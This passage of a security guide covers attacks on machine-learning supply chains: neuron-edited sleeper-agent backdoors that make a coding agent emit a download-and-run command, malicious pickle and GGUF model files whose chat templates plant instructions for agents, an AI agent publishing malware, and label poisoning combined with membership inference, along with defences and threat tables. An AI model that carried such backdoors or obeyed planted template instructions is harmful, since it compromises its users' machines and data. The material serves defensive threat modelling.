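Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft studied both sides of the problem. Their attack, Lazarus, edits a model's weights directly. Each layer of a language model has thousands of neurons, and each neuron responds to some pattern in the text and makes certain next tokens more or less likely. Some neurons hardly ever respond. The researchers rewrote a few of these dormant neurons in the last layer so that each would respond to the trigger and make the model more likely to produce one token of the attacker's command. A seven-token command, which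 is long enough to download and run a script, needs about seven neurons.

Researchers used 23 examples to edit seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of an 8-billion-weight model. The model then predicted the whole command in at least 98.8% of test recordings that contained the trigger and in none that did not. On a 27-billion-weight model, the success rate was 51.0% with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400. These figures come from recorded sessions in which the researchers supplied the earlier tokens of the command, so a live agent might complete it less often.

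The edits were hard to detect from the model's performance. The edited 27-billion-parameter model completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks, compared with 41 for the original. Each model attempted each task only once, so a difference of four could easily be chance.

The measured results in Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) are more mixed than its description of the threat as detectable by frontier AI agents. Zeng and colleagues gave two AI models 114 edited and 103 unedited checkpoints, one at a time, with two hours for each and no original for comparison. They also built a statistical detector that combines five measurements, such as whether a neuron has unusually large output weights.

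| Method | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 (72.8%) | 1 of 103 (1.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 (56.1%) | 2 of 103 (1.9%) |
| Statistical detector | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 3 of 31 (9.7%) |

GPT-6 Astra's low false-alarm rate is less impressive than it looks, because it reached no verdict on the 102 clean models it did not flag. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 96 of the clean models but also cleared 47 edited ones. A team that asks an AI model to audit a checkpoint should therefore distinguish "clean" from "undetermined" and treat neither as proof.

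An alarm's usefulness depends on the base rate, as in membership inference. Suppose attackers have edited one in 1,000 of the 100,000 checkpoints on a public site. The statistical detector would flag about 91 of the 100 edited models and about 9,700 clean ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. The number of false alarms is uncertain because the estimate is based on three among 31 clean models, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. The site's staff would face thousands of pointless investigations, but the clinic needs only one model and could respond to a false alarm by picking another with little trouble.

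The detector's test was also fairly easy. All the edited checkpoints came from the same attack on three base models, and the detector's training data included variants of the same edits. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the detector still needs testing on other kinds of edit. An attacker who knows the five measurements could try to keep them normal.

Comparing a checkpoint with the original model is more reliable. In *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026), Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says that reliable detection requires this comparison and that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe." Honest fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, whereas Lazarus changes a few groups of weights a great deal.

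That difference helps only against edits like those of Lazarus. Syros and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, so their changes would probably be widely spread and resemble those of an honest fine-tune. The web developer should still make the comparison, since it takes little effort if the publisher has named the base model. A few heavily altered neurons are a good reason to reject the checkpoint, but she should not accept it just because she finds none.

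### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A team may not need to detect a backdoor if it can stop the trigger from reaching the model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explore this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, a theoretical reply to the earlier proof. In the simplest case, the true function f is a sum of fixed multiples of the inputs, so f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). To find f(x) for a suspicious input x, the team picks a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. The model never receives x itself, so a trigger hidden in x is scrambled.

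One estimate could still be wrong, so the team repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the median. If the model is wrong on 1% of the scrambled inputs, each estimate is wrong at most 2% of the time. The median of 11 estimates can be wrong only if at least six are, which happens at most about three times in 100 million.

The guarantee covers even undetectable backdoors and requires no access to the weights. But it depends on the true answers having a suitable mathematical form, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function. The urgency of a booking request has no known form like this, and adding a random number to a sentence does not produce a meaningful request. The method is promising for some numerical predictions, but it is not yet useful for the coding agent.

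Researchers have also proposed methods for language models. Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, a Russian news report from November, describes three. They suit teams in different positions:

| Method | What the team needs | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the directions in a fine-tuning adapter that carry the backdoor and remove them mathematically | The adapter, a small set of weights added during fine-tuning | Attack success fell from nearly 100% to under 10% |
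| Add extra blocks during training, steer the backdoor into one of them and switch it off afterwards | Control of the fine-tuning | Fell from 100% to between 0% and 10% in most tests |
| Plant known backdoors in copies of the model, find the components they share, suppress those and retrain briefly | The weights, but neither the trigger nor a clean copy | Worked against several kinds of attack; no rate given |

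The web developer could not use the second method, because the stranger has already finished training the model. The method would suit the clinic if the clinic fine-tuned a trusted model on data of doubtful origin. Only the third method is designed for a finished model that the team knows nothing about, and it is the only one for which Antipov gives no figures.

Even if the remaining success rate is only 10%, an attacker who can show the agent the trigger 22 times would have about a 90% chance of getting into the computer. Removal makes sense as an extra precaution for a model that a team has other reasons to trust, but it is a poor reason to start using a suspicious one.

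### What an attack costs

Two reports in 2026 suggested that altering open-weight models is cheap. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), published in July, reported that Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security firm Semgrep, poisoned such a model in an hour for less than $100. In October, The Datatech Times' *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026) covered another technique, announced by the security firm Pillar Security. The outlet says an AI assistant drafted the article from the company's announcement and an editor checked it, so the article does not independently support Pillar Security's claims. Both firms also have a commercial interest in the subject.

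The research makes the low price plausible. Syros and colleagues planted each backdoor with a single rentable graphics processor, though the repair stage took four. Lazarus trains a handful of neurons for a few hundred steps. Inventing it took little human insight, since the AI program Claude Code came up with the central idea in February 2026.

Neither Microsoft experiment supports the further claim in TechNews' headline that larger models are generally more dangerous. Syros and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two model sizes they tested, and Lazarus needed far more examples to work well on the 27-billion-weight model than on the 8-billion-weight one.

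These figures cover only the cost of altering a model. The attacker also has to get someone to use it, which may be harder. Uploading it is easy. Zeng and colleagues recall that in 2023 the firm Mithril Security edited a model to repeat a falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and that it performed normally on standard benchmarks. An attacker can attract users by offering a model that performs better, as the repaired 4-billion-weight model did on one benchmark. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft has not seen criminals use Lazarus. A design team should therefore assume that an individual could carry out the attack, and admit that nobody knows how often it happens.

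### Whom to buy from, what to re-test and what to allow

The web developer can avoid relying on the stranger by downloading the original model from the company that made it, though it may score a few points lower on a programming benchmark. If she wants an altered version, she can ask the publisher which base model it started from, what changed and what evidence there is of an audit, since the number of downloads is not evidence of safety.

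Using a well-known supplier reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, because an employee or an intruder could edit or replace the weights before release. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that developers guard against such replacement by signing checkpoints and verifying where they came from at each stage of development. A valid signature, like a matching hash, rules out later changes but does not show that the publisher is honest.

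If the clinic fine-tunes the original model on a downloaded dataset, it faces the poisoning problem again. Reading a random sample of the data is useful here. At the lower of the two rates that worked in new repositories, about one training example in six was poisoned. A random sample of 30 would then have a 99.6% chance of including at least one poisoned recording, and a reader would see a strange command in the middle of an ordinary task. The same check would almost certainly miss a backdoor that needs only a few hundred documents in a huge collection.

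EN 304 223 requires the clinic to re-run evaluations on an acquired model but doesn't specify which ones. The CronList experiment is a strong reason to run them in the harness the clinic will use, with every tool switched on. The web developer should give the original and the altered model the same tasks, try the guessable triggers, and log commands, file changes and network connections as well as final answers. She needs to repeat this whenever the weights, the harness or the tools change.

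As with commands planted through web data, the most dependable defence is to limit what the agent may do. For the coding agent, the limits and their tests might look like this:

| If the agent tries to | Limit | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Delete its working folder | Keep the code in a repository that the agent cannot erase | Delete the folder and restore it |
| Alter a start-up file to spy on the user | Run the agent in an isolated environment and discard it after each session | Change the file, start a new session and check that the change is gone |
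| Let an attacker connect | Block all network connections except approved ones | Try to connect from another computer |
| Copy patients' records | Give the agent an invented database and no real passwords | Search its environment for anything that opens the real one |

The one risk these limits leave is that a backdoored model could insert a flaw into the code the agent writes for the clinic's booking application, as the models in *Sleeper Agents* did in code they wrote. Someone other than the agent has to review its changes before they go live, particularly changes to the check that controls who can see each request.

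Limiting permissions offers less protection with the urgency classifier, because a backdoor hidden by its publisher could do harm simply by producing a wrong label. The clinic could train a simpler classifier from scratch on its own 40,000 requests and measure how much accuracy it loses. If it keeps the downloaded model, it can use the label only to set the order in which the receptionist reads the requests, and require her to read all of them the same day.

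## Malicious code hidden in model files

A model file can contain ordinary malicious code that runs when someone opens the file, whereas a backdoored classifier does no harm until it makes a prediction. If the clinic's web developer opened such a file on her laptop, the attacker could copy her passwords before the model had sorted any requests, and deleting the model afterwards would not help. This attack is easier to prevent than a backdoor because engineers can block code with the methods they already use for other software.

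### Two files on Hugging Face

On 6 February 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs (2025) reported finding two such models on Hugging Face and named the technique nullifAI. Each file contained a reverse shell, a short program that connects the victim's computer to the attacker's and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's computer.

Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either model. The files were malformed, which kept the scanner from recognising the harmful instructions but did not stop Python from running them. ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours. CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in a catalogue of software supply-chain attacks, confirms that Hugging Face also changed the scanner to recognise threats in malformed files.

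Neither account names a victim. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a test of a new method, because they didn't imitate any popular model. The usual loading function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, could not open the files as uploaded, so most people who tried would probably have seen only an error message.

### Why opening a file can run code

Serialization turns a model in a computer's memory into a file, and loading the file reverses the process. Python, the main language of machine learning, has its own serialization format called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python follows in order. Some instructions create simple objects such as numbers and lists, while others import a function by name from any library on the computer and call it with values from the file.

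A machine-learning library needs those calls to rebuild its own kinds of object, but an attacker can use them to run operating-system commands. Public warnings about this go back to 2011, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025).

Hugging Face created another format, safetensors, to share weights that "couldn't execute arbitrary code" (Hugging Face, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026). A safetensors file begins with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers. For the clinic's classifier, the header might state that the first layer has 768 × 768 numbers of four bytes each and takes up the first 2,359,296 bytes of data. Only the numbers follow the header. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker can't add one to the file. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the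 default* reports that an outside audit supported making the format the default.

But Safetensors protects only the weights. The computer also needs code that describes how the layers fit together. For a standard design, that code comes from a library the user already has, but for a new one the publisher often supplies Python files, which run only if the user turns on a setting such as `trust_remote_code`. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million repositories (model folders) on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. Much of this code is legitimate. For example, the well-known language model DeepSeek-R1 comes with such files.

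In November 2026, an attacker used this second route. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake language model that the security firm JFrog discovered. The model's files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. An AI agent had published the model, and fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and exposed the agent's keys. Five hours later, the same account published a model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The site disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no real victim. A user who insisted on safetensors would still have been at risk, because the code ran before the computer read any weights.

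### How many models still use pickle

Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories that each had at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. Of these, 44.9% contained a pickle file and 21% offered the model only as pickle. People downloaded the pickle-only models more than 400 million times a month, and over 500 of these models came from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. If the clinic refused every pickle file, it could not use some models from reputable companies.

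Safetensors has spread quickly. More than 700,000 models used it by 2025, according to *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025). But publishers who convert a model often leave the old pickle file beside the new one, so a web developer using the model has to check which file her software opens.

### Scanners and restricted loaders

A scanner typically searches a file for functions on a list of dangerous ones, while a restricted loader calls only functions on an approved list. PyTorch now uses a restricted loader by default, with a single short list for all models. PickleBall, a loader by Kellas and colleagues, analyses each library's source code to make a separate list of the functions a genuine model would need. The analysis took a median of 14 seconds per library, and the checks typically added less than 2% to loading time.

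They compared the tools on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models:

| Tool | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or refused |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan (scanner) | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer (scanner) | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

The scanners would probably miss more malware in practice. Of the 84 malicious files in the test, 82 came from collections produced by earlier scans of Hugging Face, so the test included almost no malware of the kind that scans overlook.

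The PyTorch loader's 95 refusals overstate the problem, because all of them involved models from four of the 16 libraries in the test. In a broader sample of 1,426 pickle-only repositories, 15.4% contained a model that the loader would refuse. The clinic can therefore leave the restriction on and choose another model if the first one fails to load. It should also check that its library does not switch the restriction off, as the text-analysis library flair does to keep its models working.

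*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) describes an attack that gets past the loader, so the loader's perfect score on malicious models no longer holds. Kellas and colleagues also leave open whether an attacker could do damage using only the functions that PickleBall allows.

A "Safe" label can mean that no scanner supported the file's format. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* describes a test in which working attacks were uploaded to Hugging Face with the company's permission. Two were in the Skops format, which none of the site's scanners supported, and both were labelled "Safe". Some harmless models that contained a small custom function were labelled "Unsafe".

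The same researchers found six flaws in the loading software of Skops and of Keras, another machine-learning library, each of which let a model file run code. Both store a model's structure as text, which sounds safer than pickle, but their loaders turned names in the text into function calls. The developers have since fixed all six flaws. In the researchers' survey, a Keras setting called safe_mode cut the number of people worried about malicious code from 44 to 8 out of 53, although three of the flaws bypassed it. Google's security team told the researchers that "models are code", and loaders need security updates like any other program. In June 2026, Underhill (2026) reported a flaw in Hugging Face's own software that let malicious models run code, in *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution*.

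### Malware that the loader never runs

An attacker can also use a model file only to carry malware. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, traces the idea to EvilModel, a 2021 paper on hiding a program in the least significant bits of the weights. The loader treats those bits as part of ordinary numbers, so the malware does nothing until a separate program extracts and starts it. Blocking that program stops the attack.

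Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious models in GGUF, a format for running language models on one's own computer. Two of them carried a Windows program for controlling the victim's machine, placed after the weights, where the loader stops reading. To get the program started, the attacker changed the file's chat template, a small piece of code that prepares the text the model reads. The new template contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command, and a user who copied and ran that command would start the malware. In the other three models, a certain phrase in the user's message made the template insert an instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script.

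The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title are 2,428 downloads. One person can download a file several times, and the first two models could infect only users who also ran the command. The count of five covers only GGUF files, not all malicious models on the site. Dobler (2026) reported in *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* that Hugging Face had blocked the five models, but Faisal (2026) found in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another source of models.

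The safetensors loader would have rejected the two files with the added program, because it rejects any file that contains more data than its header declares. It would not detect malware in the weights themselves, and models in safetensors format also come with chat templates, which are stored in a separate file.

### What a signature proves

The hashes that EN 304 223 requires developers to release are useful only if an intruder cannot replace them along with the files. A digital signature solves this problem. The publisher computes the hash and signs it with a secret key, as *Sentry* (2025) describes for models and datasets, and the web developer checks the signature with the matching public key. An intruder can change the file but cannot sign the changed version without the secret key. The web developer still has to get the public key from somewhere the intruder does not control.

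A valid signature, like a matching hash, is not evidence that the publisher is honest. Whoever uploaded the nullifAI models could have signed them, and the signatures would have passed every check.

A signature protects only the files it covers. Publishers often sign only the weights, according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), so an attacker can alter a chat template or a settings file without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole package prevents this. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification does so by covering the hashes of the files in a model's folder. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but the signature protects users only if they check it, which *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes is still a manual step on download.

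Conversion creates another gap, which *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines for quantized models. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model fits on a smaller computer. The new file has a different hash, so the publisher's signature does not apply to it and gives no protection against anything a stranger added during conversion. The clinic can avoid this by doing the conversion itself from the signed original and signing the result with its own key.

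### Four additions to the diagram

The clinic's data-flow diagram already includes the model's publisher and the weights file. It now also needs to show each step between them and which computer that step takes place on.

| Addition | What could go wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Someone replaces the file, or the publisher uploads a new version after the clinic has checked the old one | Fix the version and check a signature that covers every file |
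| Loader | The model file or the publisher's Python code runs commands | Use safetensors, keep custom code off, restrict pickle and install updates |
| Conversion step | Opening a pickle file to convert it runs its code | Convert on an isolated machine, then sign the new file |
| Machine | Code that gets past the loader reaches passwords or patients' records | Keep both off the machine and block its outgoing connections |

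The conversion step is easy to leave out of a threat model because it may happen only once. Converting a pickle file to safetensors protects everyone who opens the new file, but somebody has to open the pickle file first. The web developer's laptop is a bad place to do this because it holds the password to the booking database. She could convert the file on a temporary machine with no network access, copy out only the safetensors file and delete the machine. Without network access, a reverse shell like the ones in the nullifAI models could not connect to the attacker.

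She can test the loader with a harmless pickle file that tries to create an empty text file. If the text file appears, the restriction is not working. McRee, writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center, advises scanning every model again before deployment in case someone has altered it in storage.

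## A worked threat model for a fraud-detection system

A team designing a real system has to deal with all these attacks at once. ETSI illustrates the provisions of its technical specification with four recurring scenarios in an accompanying guide. In one, a mid-size software company downloads an open-access classifier, trains it further on additional datasets, and hosts the result as a fraud-detection service. The model uses only transaction data and makes no inferences about people's characteristics. The scenario comes from Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the UK government commissioned.

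ETSI advises this company one provision at a time, so a full analysis needs more detail. Suppose its clients are banks, which send each card payment to the service and receive a decision. This detail and all later figures about the company are illustrative.

### What ETSI recommends for this company

ETSI tells the team to model threats to both the running service and the development environment. Attacks on the running service include membership inference, model inversion, extraction (copying the model by querying it) and evasion (adjusting a fraudulent payment until the model accepts it). Threats to the development environment include poisoning, tampering with the model, and malicious code in model files.

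ETSI's example rates poisoning, backdoors and evasion as High because they lead to costly fraud. Privacy attacks are not on that list, and the example release tests for this company also concentrate on evasion. These priorities make sense if the only concern is money lost to fraud, but the company also holds millions of people's payment records.

In one of ETSI's examples, the company finds a model that produces fewer false alarms than any other on a public site. The model has no documentation, and its developer cannot supply more details. The company adopts it anyway and records why. To reduce the risk, it scans the file for malicious code, tests the model against attacks, introduces it gradually on low-risk cases, and hires former members of the team that built it to help with testing. These precautions are sensible but cannot rule out a backdoor whose trigger the testers don't know.

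ETSI also gives an example of misuse by people with legitimate access, who could use the system to monitor someone's spending without consent. A team that thinks only about outside attackers would probably miss this.

### Assets, data flows and trust boundaries

| Data flow | Assets at risk | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher to development environment | Base model, and everything on the machine that opens it | Publisher / company |
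| Banks to training store | Past transactions | Each bank / company |
| Cardholders to banks to label store | Fraud labels | Cardholder / bank, then bank / company |
| Development environment to live service | Weights, list of input features, blocking threshold | Development / production |
| Banks to live service and back | Payment details, scores, decisions | Each bank / company |
| Live service to review screen | Flagged payments and the reasons for flagging them | Service / reviewer |

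The third flow is the easiest to overlook because it starts as customer service:

1. A cardholder tells her bank that she did not make a €150 payment.
2. An employee at the bank accepts or rejects the dispute.
3. The bank sends the outcome to the company, which labels the payment "fraud" if the bank accepted the dispute.
4. If nobody disputes a payment within 60 days, the company labels it "legitimate".
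5. Every week, the company retrains the model on the labelled payments.

Cardholders and bank employees therefore decide what the model learns, although none of them work for the company, and a cardholder can supply a label even by doing nothing.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an early example of the danger of letting the public influence a system's behaviour. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. Some of these messages just repeated what users had told it to say, so Tay is only partly an example of poisoned learning. But its designers had not prepared for users cooperating to misuse it, and the fraud company could make the same mistake with disputes.

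### Five hundred false labels

Suppose the company has 10 million transactions, of which 20,000 are confirmed frauds. An employee at one bank's dispute desk is working with a gang. She reverses the outcomes of 500 disputes over real frauds, which changes their labels to "legitimate".

The false labels make up 0.005% of the rows, but they remove 2.5% of the fraud class. The share of the fraud class is more informative because the model learns what fraud looks like from only 20,000 examples. *Robust-GBDT* (2023), a study of classifiers trained on data with label errors and rare classes, also measures errors as a share of the rare class.

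Even 2.5% understates the damage if the employee concentrates on one kind of payment. Suppose the gang plans to buy gift cards at night from a particular group of shops:

| Night-time gift-card payments | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Labelled "fraud" | 600 | 100 |
| Apparent fraud rate | 30% | 5% |

The company blocks a payment when the model estimates at least a 20% chance of fraud. If the model learns the rates in the table accurately, the company will block these payments before the attack and allow them afterwards. The employee has changed 83% of the fraud labels that matter to the gang.

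Overall accuracy would hardly reveal this, because missing all 600 frauds would lower it by only 0.006 percentage points. The share of frauds caught would fall by at most 3 points. If the test labels come from the same disputes, most of that fall would go unmeasured, because 500 of the missed frauds would count as correct decisions. The company needs a test set that its own investigators have labelled from other evidence.

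In ETSI's example, an alarm prompts this company to investigate when fraud signals rise by 20%. The team finds skewed entries in recent training data and goes back to an earlier model. The gift-card attack would not set off this alarm, because it reduces the number of signals. If the model normally flags 40,000 of the 10 million payments, losing these 2,000 would lower the total by 5%. The company should therefore also watch for falls in fraud signals, separately for each kind of payment.

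The gang could do without the employee by making honest gift-card purchases on its own cards and never disputing them. The labels would all be true, so a check for false labels would not catch these purchases. This method is far less efficient than using false labels, however. The gang would need just over 1,000 such payments to push the apparent fraud rate below 20%, and 10,000 to reach 5%.

An attacker could also use false labels to harm a shop. If the shop had 2,000 payments, 10 of them fraudulent, 500 false disputes would raise its apparent fraud rate from 0.5% to 25.5%, and the model might start refusing its customers' payments.

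**Evidence from real models.** There is little direct evidence on payment fraud. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey, describes how attackers could poison fraud and money-laundering detectors with fraudulent transactions that look harmless. But its most striking result for random label flipping, a drop in accuracy from 92.3% to 65.1%, is for photographs. Spam filtering is a closer parallel. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), another survey, reports that relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate significantly weakened spam filters. It adds that a victim may notice the errors in testing, but only after paying for the training.

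The choice of model may also affect how vulnerable the system is to false labels. When a company has to explain its decisions, ETSI suggests replacing a deep neural network with a simpler model, such as gradient boosting. Gradient boosting builds a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. A false label looks like an error, so later trees may concentrate on fitting it. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) describes mislabelled data as a known weakness of boosting and predicts that such models will generally be vulnerable. Before choosing a model for its explainability, the company should use its own data to measure how vulnerable that model is to false labels.

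Frequent retraining adds another risk. *PACOL* (2023), a study of models that learn from a stream of data, found that attackers can make a model worse at a task it has already learned without touching that task's data. Poisoned labels for one kind of payment might therefore weaken fraud detection for another, so the company should test the model on every known kind of fraud after each retraining.

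**Correcting suspicious labels.** *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) proposes an automatic method for finding suspicious training examples and relabelling them. This could help with scattered false labels, but it could also relabel the first few cases of a new fraud as legitimate, because they may look like labelling errors among many similar legitimate payments. The company would do better to send suspicious labels to an investigator than to change them automatically.

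### Poisoning that exposes other people's payments

False labels can also help an attacker with membership inference. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that poisoning the training data with a few mislabelled examples can make it much easier to infer whether someone else's record is in it.

Suppose an engineer at one bank suspects that a customer of another bank paid a fertility clinic €150 on 3 May. He manages his bank's connection to the fraud service, so he can submit transactions, report disputes and request scores. Before the next retraining, he submits several copies of the suspected payment and reports them all as fraud. After the retraining, he requests a score for the same payment.

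The false copies train the model to treat such a payment as fraudulent. If the real payment is in the training data with the label "legitimate", it is an exception to that pattern and has an unusually large influence on the score. The engineer looks for that influence. Correctly labelled copies would be useless to him, because the model would classify the payment as legitimate with high confidence whether or not the real one was in the training data.

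The attack is exact for a very simple classifier that takes a majority vote among the three most similar training examples. The attacker adds three examples:

| Example | Label |
|---|---|
| Exact copy of the suspected payment | Legitimate |
| Exact copy of the suspected payment | Fraud |
| Slightly altered copy | Fraud |

If the real payment is in the data, the three closest examples are the real payment and the two exact copies, so "legitimate" wins by two votes to one. If it is absent, the altered copy becomes the third closest example and "fraud" wins. One query therefore shows whether the real payment is in the data, as long as no other payment is closer than the altered copy.

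Neural networks do not behave so neatly, so Tramèr and colleagues measured the effect. They chose 250 photographs at random from each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, trained models on 25,000 images at a time, and used the likelihood-ratio attack. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, eight false copies of each photograph had this effect:

| Collection | Members found without false copies | Members found with eight false copies |
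|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7% | 59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22% | 69% |

For example, models trained without poisoning were at least 99.98% confident that one photograph showed a ship, whether or not they had trained on it. After the researchers added 16 false copies, confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% in models trained on the real photograph and never above 2.4% in the others. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore revealed that the model had trained on the photograph.

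The researchers attacked all 250 photographs at once, with eight false copies of each, so each model trained on 2,000 false copies. That is a far larger share of 25,000 images than the 0.03% that eight copies make up. The researchers got similar results with only 50 photographs, so the attack does not seem to depend on the large total.

Poisoning helped the attacker most against the records that had been safest. Among the 5% of photographs hardest to infer, four false copies raised the share of members found from 0.1% to 43%. Removing unusual records can protect a model against ordinary membership inference, but it would not be enough here because the attacker can make an ordinary record unusual.

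Poisoning also reduces the computation the attack needs. With 16 false copies, an attacker who trained no shadow models and used one confidence threshold for every record still found 43% of members at the same false-positive rate. Without poisoning, that method did no better than guessing.

The researchers also tried a related attack on tabular census data about 48,842 people, which is closer to payment records, and inferred a person's gender from a model that predicted income. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, 16 false copies raised the share of women correctly identified from 1% to 30%. The company cannot assume that its risk is the same, because a single payment among 10 million may influence a model less than a person in a much smaller table.

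An attacker who supplies much of the training data can use poisoning to expose more than a few chosen targets. When the attacker controlled half the training images and gave them all the same label, the attack identified 16% of the other party's members, up from 9%. Two banks that each contribute half the records in a shared training set would be in a similar position.

### Why separate rows miss the attack

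A threat table might have one row for poisoning and another for membership inference. The poisoning row lists missed fraud as the harm, so the team tests how much fraud the model catches, which eight false labels would hardly change. The membership inference row lists an attacker who can only send queries, so the team tests a model trained on clean data. The model could pass both tests and still be vulnerable to the engineer.

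To find such combinations, the team can list everything each person is able to do:

| Person | Add transactions | Influence labels | Query the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardholder | Yes, by paying | Yes, by disputing or staying silent | Sees only whether a payment succeeds |
| Bank's dispute employee | No | Yes | No |
| Bank's engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company's reviewer | No | Yes | Sees flagged payments |

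The engineer is the most worrying attacker in the table because he can both change the training data and observe the result. A cardholder can also do both, but to a lesser extent.

### Later versions of the combined attack

The company could stop the engineer from using the original attack by returning only "approve" or "decline". *Chameleon* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2023) combined fixed numbers of false copies with an earlier label-only attack, and the combination identified no members at a 1% false-positive rate. With too many false copies, the model misclassifies the target whether or not the target was in the training data.

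Their own attack adjusts the number of false copies for each target. The attacker trains models without the target and adds false copies until those models start to misclassify it. At that point, a model also trained on the real record will often still classify it correctly. On CIFAR-10, the attack found 22.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 1.3% for the best earlier label-only attack. It needed an average of 1.4 false copies and 64 queries per target. On a table of shopping records, it found 45.8%.

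*Privacy Backdoors* (2024) criticises the strong assumption that an attacker can add to the sensitive training data. Its attack instead poisons the pre-trained model, so that a model fine-tuned from it leaks more about the fine-tuning data. Both routes are open against the fraud company, because banks supply its labels and a stranger may have published its base model.

*What Really is a Member?* (2025), by contrast, uses poisoning to discredit membership inference, so a company that runs its privacy test on poisoned data could get a misleading result.

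*Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) proposes defending against membership inference by making a model less confident in its predictions. In a test on CIFAR-10 with eight false copies per target, this cut the share of members found from 52.44% to 0.34%. The company would have to check that the less confident scores still separated fraud from ordinary payments. Differential privacy also works, but Chaudhari and colleagues found that an epsilon of 4, which reduced their attack's success to 0%, lowered the model's accuracy from 84.3% to 49.4%. At an epsilon of 100, the attack still found 6.1% of members.

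### The full threat table

The table also needs evidence on evasion. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) introduces a reinforcement-learning attack on card-fraud detectors and describes the lack of research on such attacks as a potential weakness in existing systems. The same researchers are studying a defence that trains the model to rely on features the attacker cannot control or does not know. For example, a thief can choose the amount and the shop but not the cardholder's past spending.

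| Threat | Attacker and access | Effect | Design response | Test | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label poisoning | Bank employee who can reverse disputes | Model allows one kind of fraud | Second approval, limit on changes per person | Reverse 500 labels in a copy of the data and retrain | Colluding employees, or a gang making honest payments |
| Evasion | Thief who can try payments and see which succeed | Fraudulent payments pass | Features he cannot control, alerts for repeated probing | Run an evasion attack against the service | New methods, patient attackers |
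| Extraction | Bank engineer with many queries | Attacker practises evasion on a private copy | Query limits, no detailed scores | Train a copy using only the permitted queries | Slow copying over months |
| Membership inference | Bank engineer who knows a payment's details | Confirms that the payment happened | Less overfitting, no detailed scores | Attack the model with a fixed pass mark | A few unusual payments stay exposed |
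| Poisoning plus membership inference | Bank engineer who can add labels and query | Exposes even ordinary payments | Separate the two permissions, search for near-identical payments with opposite labels | Repeat the privacy test with false copies | Two colluding employees |
| Model inversion | Bank engineer who knows most of a record | Fills in a missing detail, such as the type of shop | Remove features that add little accuracy | Hide one detail and compare with guesses made without the model | Details that are easy to guess anyway |
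| Backdoor in base model | Publisher, before download | Payments with a trigger pass | Separate fraud rules that the model cannot override | Compare decisions with a model trained from scratch | Unknown triggers |
| Malicious model file | Publisher or intruder who can alter the file | Theft of training data | Safe format, isolated machine | Open a harmless test file that tries to run code | Flaws in the loading software |
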